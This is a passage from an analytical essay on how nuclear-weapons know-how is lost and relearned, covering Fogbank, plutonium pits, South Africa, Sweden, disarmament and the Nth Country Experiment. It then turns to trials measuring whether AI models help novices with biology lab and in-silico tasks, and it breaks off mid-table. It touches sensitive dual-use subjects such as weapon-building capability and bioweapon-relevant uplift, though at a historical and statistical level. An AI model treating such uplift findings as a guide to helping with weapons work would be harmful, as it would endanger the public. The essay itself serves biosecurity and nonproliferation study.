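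Iraq shows how delay can give an unrelated event time to stop a nuclear programme. It met most of Dennis's conditions, and Braut-Hegghammer estimates that it was only a few years from success when Saddam invaded Kuwait. If the programme had moved five years faster, Iraq might have had a bomb before the war.

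## Knowledge lost and relearned after production stops

Iraq, Libya and the other buyers were trying to make something they had never made. A state that returned to nuclear weapons after a long hiatus would be trying to recover an ability it once had, helped by old files and perhaps old hardware. No state has yet done this with a whole bomb. The cases that come closest to showing uninvention as it happens are the United States, which has twice stopped making an essential part of its warheads and later had to start again, and South Africa and Sweden, which gave up their weapons programmes altogether.

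### The Fogbank delay

Fogbank is the code name of a material in some American warheads. Its composition and purpose are secret. According to the Washington Examiner's *The Fog of War*, the Y-12 weapons plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, produced Fogbank in one of its buildings from 1975 to 1989, and by 1993 the government had marked the building for decommissioning. Only a small pilot plant that had made batches for testing remained.

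In 2000 the NNSA began a programme to refurbish the W76, a warhead that the Navy carries on submarine missiles, and found that it needed Fogbank again. *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that the NNSA had kept few records of how the material was made in the 1980s, and that almost everyone with expertise in making it had retired or left.

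The NNSA recognised the danger at the outset. It planned to build a new plant early enough to leave two years for relearning the process, practise in the pilot plant during construction, and consider a substitute material that was easier to make.

All three plans went wrong. The new plant opened about a year late, partly because the NNSA and its contractor disagreed about which safety rules applied. It was the first new manufacturing facility at Y-12 in thirty years, so the people building it had little recent experience of such projects. Work in the pilot plant stopped in 2003, when the NNSA moved the money to other warheads, and resumed on a smaller scale in 2004. The NNSA dropped the substitute early on because it had made Fogbank before and was confident it could do so again.

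In March 2007 staff discovered problems with the finished batches. The NNSA declared a "Code Blue", which made Fogbank a priority for the laboratories and factories, but they could not fix the problems in time. The first refurbished warhead, due in September 2007, was finished in September 2008. GAO put the extra cost at $69 million. Solving the production problems took $22 million of this, and developing a substitute after all took $23 million. The remaining $24 million went to keeping the assembly plant in Texas on standby and included keeping its technicians in practice while they had nothing to assemble.

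### What the first makers had not known

Los Alamos published its own account, "Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained", in 2009. TWZ's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* quotes the laboratory's statement that most of the people from the original production "were no longer available", and reports that staff rebuilt the process from historical records. The material they made this way in a modern plant was not good enough.

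Chemjobber (2011), a blog about the chemical industry, gives the reason in a passage that appears to come from the Los Alamos article. The quality of the final material depended on a feature of the old process that the new plant did not reproduce. In most industries, this difference would have counted as an improvement. Staff went back to the development records and found that later stages of production had always relied on the feature. The original makers had never tested for it or controlled it because they did not know that it mattered.

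This loss is stranger than the ones Collins found among the laser builders. A builder of a working laser could usually have pointed out the badly placed component if a visitor had asked the right question, but nobody could have told the NNSA what was special about the old Fogbank process. Interviewing every retired worker in time would have produced a sincere but incomplete account, and a textbook by the best of them would have had the same gap.

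The old plant had nevertheless made good Fogbank for fourteen years. Its workers repeated what had worked, with the same equipment and similar supplies, and so reproduced the crucial feature without noticing it. Continuous production can therefore preserve an ability that nobody in the factory fully understands. That protection ended when the NNSA closed the plant. A team that then changed something for good reasons had no way of knowing what other effects the change had.

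More complete records might still have helped. Even when writers don't know the cause of a result, they may record measurements that let someone else discover it later. Something like this happened with Fogbank. Once staff had a failed product to explain, the old development records helped them understand the fault. They also had old warheads containing good Fogbank, which a state that had destroyed all its weapons generations earlier would not have.

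The knowledge also ended up more explicit than before. The feature had been an accident of the old plant, but staff worked out how much it mattered, and they now set it deliberately and monitor it. The knowledge had been lost, but once people found the cause by experiment, they could fairly easily write it down as an instruction for others to follow.

### Lost knowledge or bad management

In the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), the NNSA denied that it had forgotten the recipe and said it had met only the difficulties expected when starting to make any complex material. It conceded that the retirement of experienced staff had complicated the work, but said the new Fogbank was at least as good as the original.

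The agency's denial depends partly on what counts as knowing how to make the material. The agency had enough of a recipe to build a plant and run it, but for about a year the plant produced unusable material. An organisation in that position does not know how to make the material, even if it has a written recipe.

The agency has a better case on how much of the delay lost knowledge explains. GAO blamed management for most of the delay, and noted that the plant opened a year late and the warhead was also a year late. The dates support this. The plant started work around the spring of 2006, and the NNSA says that successful production of Fogbank began in the spring of 2008. Relearning therefore took about two years from the plant's opening, almost exactly as long as the planners had allowed. If the plant had opened on time, the Navy might have had its warheads on time and Fogbank might have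 attracted little attention.

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *More Fog on FOGBANK* (2009) likewise argued that poor planning mattered at least as much as a shortage of trained staff. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* went further, arguing that production only needed renewed emphasis. Nuclear Watch favours disarmament and opposed a proposed new warhead, whose supporters had cited Fogbank as proof that the old ones could not be maintained for ever. Most commentators on Fogbank had a reason to make the loss look large or small. GAO had less at stake, although its investigators had been asked to examine management and were therefore likely to find management problems.

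Two years is still a long time for one material, particularly for an agency with its own laboratories and a pilot plant where staff had already practised. Money was hardly a constraint, since the $69 million was about 3 per cent of the $2.1 billion the NNSA estimated it had spent on extending warhead lives between 2003 and 2008.

The NNSA also had difficulty because it was trying to reproduce an old material exactly, which not every state that rearmed would need to do. The Navy strongly preferred Fogbank because warheads containing it had worked in nuclear tests, and in 2000 the laboratory's simulations were not good enough to show that a substitute would behave the same way. By 2007 the simulations had improved, and Los Alamos expected to approve the substitute by the end of 2009. A government free to choose its materials again might have avoided Fogbank, but it would then have had to understand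 a less familiar design.

Other refurbishments ran into similar trouble. When the NNSA overhauled the B61 bomb, it no longer produced one critical material and could not make a satisfactory replacement. It changed some of its objectives and reused the original material from other B61s it was dismantling. An earlier overhaul, of the W87 warhead, ran about two years late and more than $300 million over budget, partly because the production complex had decayed. In its own review of the W87 project, the agency warned against assuming that "we did it before so we can do it again", but it was already making that assumption about Fogbank.

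GAO later reported that the NNSA had not acted on its advice to leave enough time in the W76 schedule for unexpected technical problems, and that newer warhead programmes had the same weakness. In 2020 a GAO director told Congress that future warheads would need explosives that the NNSA had not made at scale since 1993.

### Plutonium parts after Rocky Flats

The plutonium cores of American warheads, called pits, are a better test of whether documents can preserve knowledge than Fogbank, whose documents were poor. The Rocky Flats Plant in Colorado made thousands of pits until 1989, when production stopped permanently after federal agents raided the plant over environmental offences. Ritchie notes that the closure all but forced the government to stop making its newest submarine warhead, the W88, and that officials in the 1990s expected to need at least 12 years to move the lost capabilities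 elsewhere.

The records from Rocky Flats were much fuller than those for Fogbank. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) reports that the plant's teams documented every process in detail, and that staff who make pits today still use these records to make better decisions. Los Alamos also had plutonium specialists and a working plutonium building, so the country had never stopped handling plutonium.

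The restart was still slow. Los Alamos National Laboratory announced in its *Nuclear Weapons Journal* (2007) that it had produced pits fit for the stockpile, 18 years after Rocky Flats stopped making them. It made about thirty for the W88 over the next few years before production stopped again, and in 2013 safety concerns halted much of the work in its plutonium building. The NNSA announced the first approved pit for a new warhead, the W87-1, in October 2024. Congress had set a target of 80 pits a year by 2030, 30 from Los Alamos and 50 from a new plant in South Carolina, but the agency has acknowledged that it will miss the date. By 2024 its cost estimate for the South Carolina plant had risen to between $18 billion and $25 billion, more than twice the estimate of three years earlier.

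Pits took 18 years to return to production and Fogbank about 19, even though the government did not decide to make Fogbank again until 2000. If good records mattered most, pits should have returned much sooner than Fogbank. But the comparison is unfair, because plutonium is far more dangerous and needs much more expensive buildings. The government was also in no hurry after the Cold War, since it had thousands of spare pits from dismantled warheads. It spent much of the 18 years deciding what to build and paying for it, and a better manual would not have shortened that part.

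The records probably reduced the number of mistakes once work had started. Nobody has published an estimate of the time they saved, and no parallel team tried to make pits without them. The case shows that a government can have a detailed description of a successful process, experts in the material and plenty of money, and still need many years to recover a small fraction of its old output. For a large arsenal, the lack of a factory may be a greater obstacle than the lack of skill, though a state that wanted only a few weapons would need far less production capacity and skill.

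### Recording what people know

The American laboratories are now trying to avoid another Fogbank, and staff turnover after the recent hiring has made this urgent. Brian Albright, a senior Los Alamos physicist, says that more than half of the laboratory's staff have worked there for less than five years, which makes mentoring harder. He adds that the laboratory has its largest technical workforce ever but publishes fewer journal articles than it used to.

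Part of the effort is archival. Since 1943 the laboratory has accumulated millions of documents about weapons, many typed or handwritten, and has lacked a good way to search them. Its staff calculated that one person would need about 2,000 years to catalogue and index them all.

A new AI tool called Terrier is meant to solve this problem. Its developers began by interviewing weapons experts and mapping the main concepts and how they are connected. This was slow, so they now use language models to summarise the documents and pick out keywords, which experts can then review. Researchers with the right clearance can ask Terrier questions in ordinary language and search more than two million documents, including papers from Rocky Flats. It returns results from the documents themselves rather than composing a general answer, and users can ask follow-up questions.

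Jennifer Roos, the project's technical lead, points out that most of the people who created eighty years of information are no longer at the laboratory. Terrier should help their successors with the most common kind of loss, in which information was written down but nobody can find it. With Fogbank, it might have helped people find the relevant development records sooner. But the people running the new plant would still have needed a reason to ask about a feature that everyone thought unimportant, and in 2007 they had no such reason until a run of bad batches.

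Los Alamos uses mentoring and the deliberate transfer of tacit knowledge as well as documents, according to Jason Kritter, who runs the division in charge of its weapons data. More than 2,300 university students worked at the laboratory in the 2025 financial year. Staff also practise by running experiments. In September 2025 a team used the laboratory's proton accelerator to film plutonium under shock for the first time since 2007. One of the team's leaders had been working towards the experiment since 2016.

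The laboratory pays for so much teaching that its experienced managers probably believe the archive is not enough, but this isn't evidence that the teaching works. The laboratory has published no comparison of recruits who had mentors with recruits who had only the documents, and a magazine it produces about itself is unlikely to report failures.

### South Africa and Sweden

South Africa is the only country that has built its own nuclear weapons and then given them up. It had six complete bombs when President F. W. de Klerk ended the programme around 1990. Workers dismantled them, the government joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, and de Klerk told parliament about the weapons in 1993. By then officials had destroyed thousands of technical documents on the bombs' design and manufacture.

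The South African government destroyed the explicit knowledge from its weapons programme but not the tacit knowledge, because the hundreds of people who had worked on the weapons still had their experience. In 1994 a group of dismissed workers threatened to reveal what they knew unless they received more money. Engineering skill from the wider nuclear industry also remained available. A decade later, police found equipment for Libya's enrichment programme at a South African engineering firm, and courts convicted two engineers who had taken part in the Khan network's business there.

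South Africa also kept its nuclear power station, its research reactor and a stock of highly enriched uranium. In the mid-1990s it could presumably have rebuilt its bombs fairly quickly by calling the same people back. That is less clear now, because someone who was 30 when the programme ended is about 66. If MacKenzie and Spinardi are right, the country has been steadily losing its bomb-building skill for 36 years while keeping much of the surrounding nuclear industry, though only another attempt to build a bomb could confirm this.

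Ritchie cites a study by Steven Flank that describes the South African programme as a large technological system that people built and later dismantled. On that view, shredding the papers was a small part of the change. The organisation was gone, the staff had scattered, and the new democratic government had no use for the weapon.

Sweden stopped earlier, before it had built a bomb. Its defence research institute began studying nuclear weapons soon after Hiroshima, and by the late 1950s many officers and politicians wanted them. Others objected, money was short, and successive governments put off a decision while allowing a good deal of relevant research. Sweden signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, and the remaining work wound down over the next few years.

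Much of the expertise went into other work. Swedish industry designed and built power reactors, and the defence institute's scientists became specialists in detecting other countries' nuclear tests. In 2012 Sweden sent the last few kilograms of plutonium from its early research to the United States. Most of the people who had thought hardest about a Swedish bomb have retired or died, but the country still trains nuclear engineers and physicists for civil work.

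Sweden never had the complete ability to build nuclear weapons, so it is a poor example of losing that ability. It better supports MacKenzie and Spinardi's own reservation about related industries. Related skills can outlive a weapons programme by half a century if power stations and research institutes keep using them, while skills with no other use disappear.

### Killing people for what they know

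The belief that crucial knowledge is in people's heads has also motivated killings. Between 2010 and 2012, attackers in Tehran killed four scientists and engineers whom foreign governments or the press linked to Iran's nuclear programme. Iran blamed Israel, which rarely commented. In 2020, another attack killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, whom international inspectors had identified as the leader of Iran's earlier weapons-related research. During the war of June 2025, Israel acted openly, and its ambassador in Paris said it had killed at least 14 leading nuclear scientists.

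The ambassador argued that losing the whole group had set Iran back many years. MacKenzie and Spinardi's interviewees thought that the skill in the United States was concentrated in a few dozen people who had worked together for decades. If the same was true in Iran, killing a large share of such a group should seriously damage the programme, because their successors might have the papers but lack the judgement to use them.

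Others were unconvinced. Mark Fitzpatrick, a former American non-proliferation official, thought the blueprints would survive and the next generation of doctoral students would work it out. David Lammy, then Britain's foreign secretary, said air strikes could not destroy what Iran had learned over several decades. Rafael Grossi, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, said nobody could disinvent Iran's knowledge or its industrial capacity.

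These statements are partly about different kinds of expertise. Iran's enrichment work involved thousands of people and continued after every killing. It reached far higher levels after 2020 than before, so the earlier deaths did not remove that ability. But most of the victims of 2025 were reportedly important for their knowledge of weapons, a field where Iran had far fewer experts and had never completed a bomb. The growth of enrichment is weak evidence about how well Iran could replace that smaller group.

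Iran had also taken care to preserve its written knowledge. In 2018 Israeli agents removed an archive of its earlier weapons research from a warehouse in Tehran, including tens of thousands of pages that Iran had kept for some fifteen years. Fogbank had raised the question of whether new people could make good use of such records, and outsiders cannot observe whether people in Iran could do so with copies.

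Killing scientists is a less effective way to uninvent nuclear weapons than a hiatus in production. It removes senior people but leaves their students and the organisation that employed them, and it may strengthen a government's wish for the bomb. It could therefore cause a delay without a lasting loss of knowledge. Even if the killings worked, there would be a strong moral and legal objection to them, since scientists are ordinarily civilians.

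The United States took a very different approach when the Soviet Union collapsed. Ritchie describes how Washington feared that unpaid weapons scientists would sell their expertise and, from the early 1990s, helped fund civilian research for them through new centres in Moscow and Kyiv. Both policies were based on the assumption that files and machines are worth much less without skilled people. Paying the scientists had two advantages: they had no reason to hide, and they could become skilled at something else.

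### How to make disarmament hard to reverse

A central question in the disarmament debate is how long such losses last. Ritchie treats irreversibility as a matter of degree. At one extreme, a state dismantles its warheads but keeps the components, factories and staff, and at the other, it gives up the weapons and every means of producing them. He suggests that one could go further and restrict civil nuclear power, but does not claim that lasting disarmament requires this.

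He borrows a distinction from research on how technologies disappear. In weak decline, people stop making something but the equipment, skills and organisations survive, so they can start again without much trouble. In strong decline, these are gone or no longer fit together. By 2000, Fogbank had moved from weak towards strong decline, though nobody in charge had intended it to.

His main example is the whole American weapons complex in the 1990s. Once the Soviet Union was gone, senior officials lost interest in nuclear weapons, and nuclear posts no longer helped officers' careers. The laboratories struggled to keep experts, while environmental and safety problems closed production plants. Critics accused the government of shrinking the complex on purpose, which they called "erosion by design", and Congress ordered repeated reviews. The government then spent heavily to stop the decline, largely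 through stockpile stewardship.

Ritchie concludes that a nuclear weapons complex takes constant effort to maintain and might decay quickly in a disarmed country. The example supports the first point well but the second less so, because a worried government noticed the decline and reversed much of it within about a decade. A disarmed government that came to fear a rival could try to do the same, although it would have more to rebuild.

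Ritchie concedes that no process can guarantee irreversibility, and that a state determined to rebuild whatever the time and cost would probably succeed. He also accepts that a simple bomb delivered by aircraft would be much easier to recover than a compact modern warhead for a missile. His argument is therefore stronger for the major powers' current arsenals than for the few crude weapons that a frightened government might settle for. Ritchie discloses that the British Foreign Office funded the research. He responds to sceptics who suspect that a nuclear-armed government would sponsor such work only for show, or to prove that disarmament cannot last, and he concludes that disarmament could last.

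### Whether the ability to rebuild could deter

In *The Abolition* (1984), Jonathan Schell proposed using the surviving knowledge as a deterrent. States would dismantle their weapons but keep the ability to make new ones within weeks. A government tempted to cheat would know that its victims could soon rearm and retaliate, so factories and blueprints would deter it as missiles had before. Under this plan, states could abolish nuclear weapons before their governments trusted each other.

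The scheme depends on a state keeping its ability to build weapons, and Ford's warning about relearning applies here. If designers lose their judgement when they have nothing to design, a state could be as confident of building a bomb within a few weeks as the NNSA was of remaking Fogbank in 2000, then discover in a crisis that it needed several years.

American preparations for nuclear testing, which Ritchie recounts, are the nearest thing to a trial. Since 1993 presidents have required the weapons laboratories to be able to carry out an underground test within two to three years of an order. Staff ran exercises at the Nevada site, and officials kept a list of retired people they could call back. In 2001 the Bush administration decided to shorten the period to 18 months. Conditions were favourable, because the laboratories stayed open throughout and the government wanted a real ability to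 test.

The United States' ability to conduct nuclear tests appears to have faded. A 2021 Johns Hopkins University study concluded that the country would struggle to meet its deadlines for resuming tests, since the test teams had dispersed and most of the equipment had fallen into disuse. John Hopkins, a retired Los Alamos manager, wrote in 2016 that there was "essentially no test readiness" and that staff would have to reinvent the whole process. Another analyst listed 15 specialties that the country would have to reassemble. Ritchie infers that a disarmed state, with less money and interest, would do worse.

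The inference is reasonable, but the testers were thinking mainly of well-instrumented explosions that yield scientific data. In 2017 the Department of Energy estimated that a simple test, with some of the usual procedures waived, would take six to ten months, compared with five years for a test to develop a new capability. A government that wanted only to show a rival that it could still make a bomb explode would need something closer to the simple test. However, it would have to possess a bomb, and the Americans already had thousands.

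A government could keep its skills fresher by letting engineers continue to design weapons and make parts without assembling them. Its neighbours would then see trained people, working factories and perhaps a store of material, and might reasonably suspect it of preparing to cheat. Being able to rebuild faster would make the deterrent more convincing, but it would also give others less warning of rearmament. In a crisis, each side would also have a reason to start rebuilding first, or to bomb the other's factories before they could produce anything.

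MacKenzie and Spinardi hoped that relearning would take years, which would give inspectors time to catch a country that cheated. But if the cheating went undetected, its victims would also need years to catch up. Skills might also decay more slowly in a country with a large civil nuclear industry than in one without. Inspectors would find it very hard to judge how much skill another country's engineers had kept, and a government could easily be wrong even about its own engineers.

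## Experiments on how far written help carries a beginner

A government could test how much its engineers could recover from written sources by giving the sources to capable beginners and seeing how far they get. The United States did something like this for nuclear weapons in the 1960s. In 2025 researchers began running similar experiments in biology laboratories to see whether beginners achieve more with an AI model than with the internet alone.

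### The Nth Country Experiment

In the spring of 1964, four countries had nuclear weapons and China was close to getting them. Pentagon officials wondered which country would be the last to acquire them, and called it the nth. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026) describes the secret project the officials set up at Livermore to find out whether a few good physicists could design a credible weapon from unclassified sources. The laboratory chose three young physicists with recent doctorates because they did not know how nuclear weapons work.

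The three started in a university library, reading whatever they could find about explosives and nuclear physics. Much of what they needed came from Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's programme to spread civil nuclear technology. When they wanted to run a test, they described it in writing, and an intermediary passed the description to experienced bomb designers. The designers, who stayed anonymous, calculated what would have happened and sent back the result. The physicists handed in their design in 1967, after three years of part-time work, some of it on a punched-card computer.

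At first, nobody told them whether their bomb design was any good. The Pentagon sent them to lecture at government agencies and laboratories, including Los Alamos. After their last talk, at Livermore, a weapons designer told them that their bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", about the size of the one at Hiroshima.

Nautilus concludes that the obstacle for a new nuclear state was fissile material, not know-how. The experiment supports this for design, but the physicists never had to make a part, work out why it was faulty and make a better one, or direct the hundreds of people who did such work in every real programme. Experts also judged their design only by calculation. Livermore's staff had presumably expected their first two devices to work, but both failed in 1953.

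Besides a library, the three physicists at Livermore had test results from people who knew how real bombs behaved. A small country would have to carry out its own tests, with staff who could set them up and interpret them. Reliable results can keep a team from working for months on a bad idea. It's hard to tell how much they helped here, because the government released the project's documents with heavy cuts and still keeps the physicists' list of sources secret. Nautilus also mentions "a few controlled explosions", which doesn't fit easily with its account of tests that other people calculated.

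One of the physicists later said their big advantage over the wartime scientists was knowing that a bomb could work. A state starting again after a break would know this too.

### The dispute over a crude device

The experiment bears on whether a small group with fissile material could build a crude weapon, which Theodore Taylor at first thought possible without special resources and Edward Teller dismissed as a myth. On design, the experiment supports Taylor's early view, because the three physicists were newcomers with no access to secrets and experts thought their bomb would work. But in a later analysis, Taylor, Carson Mark and others stressed the importance of specialists and hands-on experience. These matter most during construction, and the experiment stopped before that stage. Livermore had also asked for a weapon that would give a small nation some weight in foreign affairs, a more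 demanding goal than a single improvised device. A group with lower ambitions might have an easier design problem than the three physicists did, but a much harder time building the weapon.

Governments have good reasons not to settle the dispute by experiment, so people's positions on it still depend largely on how hard they think engineering is in general.

### Why biology is the nearest substitute

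No university or company could run a public trial in which beginners build parts of a nuclear weapon. Biology offers safer ways to test whether instructions can replace practical skill. Researchers can choose harmless organisms, the equipment fits in one room, an attempt takes days, and an instrument can show whether it worked. Funding is also available, because AI companies and governments worry that AI models could help someone make a biological weapon.

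Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) explain in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* that governments can limit nuclear weapons by controlling fissile material, but the starting materials in biology occur widely in nature, so a beginner's lack of skill is one of the main barriers left. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) finds that AI can make biological information easier for non-experts to get, but a lack of tacit knowledge and laboratory skill still holds them back. It describes the evidence on whether AI helps with laboratory tasks as mixed.

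Most of these studies measure uplift, which is how much more people achieve with an AI model than with ordinary resources such as web search. The comparison group has textbooks, articles, forums and films, but usually no teacher, so its success rate is evidence about how much people can achieve with written and filmed material alone.

### The Active Site trial

Active Site, a research nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the largest of the laboratory trials between June and August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind chatbots. The trial had 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, and about half of them were studying a biological subject. None had more than two weeks of practical experience in the main techniques.

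A statistician randomly assigned the participants to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet, with AI tools blocked. The other 77 could also use the best models then available from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with the usual filters against dangerous biology questions switched off. Everyone had four hours of AI training before learning which group they were in. They then had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

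Participants worked alone and could not ask anyone for help. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions for the equipment. For each task they received only a goal. They had to find a method and then pick the right supplies from a list that included useless ones. They could try as often as they liked. The scientists who judged the results did not know which participants had used AI.

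Three of the five tasks formed a core sequence modelled on producing a virus from its genetic code. Participants had to keep human cells alive over several generations, assemble pieces of DNA (molecular cloning), and produce a harmless virus that cannot multiply by itself. The other two tasks were a warm-up in measuring tiny volumes of liquid and an exercise in measuring RNA, a molecule related to DNA. The table gives the share of each group that succeeded, according to Active Site's summary.

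| Task | Internet and AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture | 69% | 55% |
| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% |

The researchers had decided in advance that the main measure would be completing the core sequence. Four people with AI completed it (5.2 per cent) and five without (6.6 per cent), so there was no sign that AI helped. But with so few finishers, different results for two participants could have reversed the order.

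The clearest difference was in cell culture, where 68.8 per cent succeeded with AI and 55.3 per cent without. The gap just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, so it could be chance. It passed the threshold among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, but that comparison is less reliable because it leaves out those who gave up. AI users also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner.

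After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in one statistical model. It estimates that AI made success at a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely. If the model's assumptions are sound, there is a 95 per cent probability that the true figure lies between 0.74 and 2.62. If 20 in every 100 beginners would succeed at a task with the internet alone, the best estimate is that 28 would succeed with AI, but the true number could plausibly be as low as 15 or as high as 52. The trial therefore can't rule out that AI did slight harm or that it doubled the success rate, but it makes a fivefold improvement very unlikely.

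The range is wide because the tasks were harder than the researchers and forecasters expected. The researchers planned the trial assuming that about 19 per cent of participants would complete the core sequence without AI and 40 per cent with it. Subject experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction) expected 12 per cent without AI and 27 per cent with it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that the forecasters' estimates of biological risk moved much closer together after they saw the results and each other's predictions.

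The results suggest that AI helped people get started. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and each step except the last step of cloning was reached by a larger share of the AI group than of the group without AI. Participants who got further may well finish if given more time. Equally, the last steps may need something that the models didn't provide.

Cell culture requires people to keep everything sterile and to tell by eye whether cells are healthy, skills that biologists usually learn from a mentor. Experts had therefore expected beginners to find it difficult, but more than half of the group without AI taught themselves in eight weeks. The result fits the view that tacit knowledge comes from practice, but it also suggests that people can acquire it quickly when mistakes do little harm and they can try as often as they like.

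The trial is a poor model of a long engineering project in two ways, one making success look harder than it would be and the other making it look easier. First, it tested each person separately, and only about 6 per cent could do everything. A team would have needed only one person for each task, and even the group without AI had several people who succeeded at each. An organisation could also have picked the most able recruits and dismissed the rest. Second, Active Site supplied the building, equipment and materials, and split the work into separate tasks with clear tests of success. People in a large project have to do all of this themselves and then make their parts fit with everyone else's. The trial could not measure whether AI helps with that, because its rules kept participants from working together.

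### Why both groups preferred video

Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Hong and colleagues suggest that sterile technique and the look of healthy cells are easier to show than to describe. A video shows how the hands move, how fast and in what order, including details the person filmed would never think to mention. In Collins's terms, a video can pass on relational tacit knowledge and give a viewer something to imitate when practising a somatic skill.

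The ratings are weaker evidence than they seem, partly because participants in the AI group could choose between models from three companies. This may have split their votes for AI, while YouTube had no serious rival among video sites. The group used AI models more often than any single internet source. People are also poor judges of what helped them. Participants who searched YouTube more did not benefit noticeably more or less from AI.

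Over the eight weeks, people who had AI came to think it less helpful, while people who lacked it became more convinced that it would have helped. Some of the disappointment may have come from how people used it. Two in five users never uploaded a picture, although a photograph of a dish of cells might have made it easier for a model to identify the problem. But people who used AI more, or uploaded more pictures, succeeded at cell culture no more often than those who did so less.

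### Wrong advice or unpractised hands

People who think tacit knowledge is the main barrier could cite the trial, but Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) offer a different explanation for part of the result in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*. With others at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND, they read the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models, and found that the models had often given wrong advice.

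In the cloning task, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a supplied set before doing any practical work. Anyone can do this at a desk by comparing sequences, so a good model should have been ideal for it. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right pieces. Only 12 went on to succeed, which looked like a failure of practical skill.

The notebooks showed that many of the 56 had ordered both right and wrong pieces and then used the wrong ones. Others had chosen an unsuitable method of joining them. Only 29 people used the right pieces and a suitable method in their last attempt. Twelve of those 29, or 41 per cent, succeeded, about twice the 21 per cent that the earlier count implied.

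This weakens the case that beginners failed because they lacked manual skill, though by how much is uncertain. The 29 who got the desk work right may have been more careful people who would have done better at the bench anyway. The figures also cover only the AI group. Participants without AI succeeded at cloning slightly more often, and the reanalysis does not show where the rest of them failed. Still, many people in the trial clearly never received the correct written help whose value it was supposed to measure.

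According to Rodriguez and colleagues, models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions. The researchers expect that a new trial could find a larger benefit. That is plausible for cloning but less obvious for cell culture, where the 2025 models already gave usable step-by-step instructions and nearly a third of the people who had them still failed.

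### Ten people at Los Alamos

Los Alamos ran a much smaller trial in which AI seemed to help more. Romero-Severson and colleagues recruited ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory and gave them three days to make harmless bacteria produce proinsulin, which the body turns into insulin. Five could use the internet, and five could also use OpenAI's ChatGPT o1.

Three of the five with AI succeeded on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. After a second attempt, the AI group had four successes. The paper gives the other group's total as three, but it reports only one further success, which would make two.

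With groups this small, the difference means little. Even if AI had no effect, at least three of the four first-time successes would have fallen in the AI group by chance about a quarter of the time. Experts also briefly helped people who were stuck, so the trial did not strictly test what anyone could do without a teacher. Romero-Severson and colleagues describe it as a pilot and think that watching how people use AI is more useful than a significance test.

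The researchers saw some limits of advice from a system that isn't in the room. In early sessions, volunteers used a version of ChatGPT that could also speak and watch video. Its instructions repeatedly included pressing a red button on machines that had none. The volunteers found talking to it distracting and mostly went back to reading. A later text version seemed to fix the red-button problem, but its answers were often so detailed that reading them slowed people down.

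A clearer answer might have fixed that last fault. The invented button is a different kind of mistake, because a model can't work out from general knowledge of biology which buttons a particular machine has. Someone has to look, and a beginner may not know what to report. A large project would involve far more of these local details than a three-day exercise, but it would also have time to correct the advice, and its staff would come to know their machines.

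### Beginners at a computer

When the whole task takes place on a screen, AI helps beginners much more. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 people with little or no experience of biology sets of difficult questions and programming problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Accuracy was about 5 per cent with the internet alone and 17 per cent with AI as well. (The study's headline figure of 4.16 compares the odds of a right answer, so it is somewhat larger than the ratio of the two percentages.) The models were mostly of the same generation as those in the Active Site trial, so better AI can't explain the difference.

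On a test of practical problems in virology, the beginners with AI scored 28 per cent, those without it 5 per cent, and experts 22 per cent. Those with AI beat the experts on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could not use AI, so this does not show that the beginners had become experts. On most tests, the best AI model scored higher by itself than the beginners did with its help, so they were evidently ignoring or spoiling some of its good answers.

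AI made no real difference on one of the eight sets of tasks, a design problem in virology for which the organisers had given everyone the published paper describing the method. The group without AI scored 58 per cent and the group with it 53 per cent. Zhang and colleagues suspect that AI mainly helps people find the right source, and so adds less once they have it. That would be an important limit for anyone who already owns a complete archive. But the models did not receive the paper, some of them refused to answer, and the organisers accidentally left out part of the instructions, so this comparison is not enough to conclude that AI can't help people understand a document they already have.

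A screen-based test measures how well people answer questions whose answers are already known. Much of the work in a large engineering project is done at a desk, and some of it involves such questions. But the project also raises new questions, and the staff learn whether they answered them correctly only when they build something. If it fails, they may have to work out which of fifty earlier decisions was wrong. Neither Zhang and colleagues' study nor any of the laboratory trials tested this kind of work.

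### Rules that experts could not state

The models in all these experiments relied on what people had already written. They might do better if they could learn from what experts do, including what experts cannot explain. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, tested this with mathematics tutoring.

They used a collection of short written conversations in which a child makes a mistake, each with a novice tutor's reply and the reply an expert teacher would have given. They showed 320 of these to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and asked it to write down how the experts think. For comparison, they used a three-step guide that other researchers wrote after interviewing four expert tutors in a serious attempt to get them to say what they know.

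The team then recruited people who had never tutored mathematics, gave them one of the guides or none, and asked each to reply to five mistakes. GPT-4o rated the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness and for caring. The team measured the gap between each beginner's score and that of an expert who had answered the same child.

| Guidance | Beginners per group | Average gap behind experts |
|---|---|---|
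| None | 99 | 0.84 points |
| Experts' own rules, from interviews | 87 | 0.43 points |
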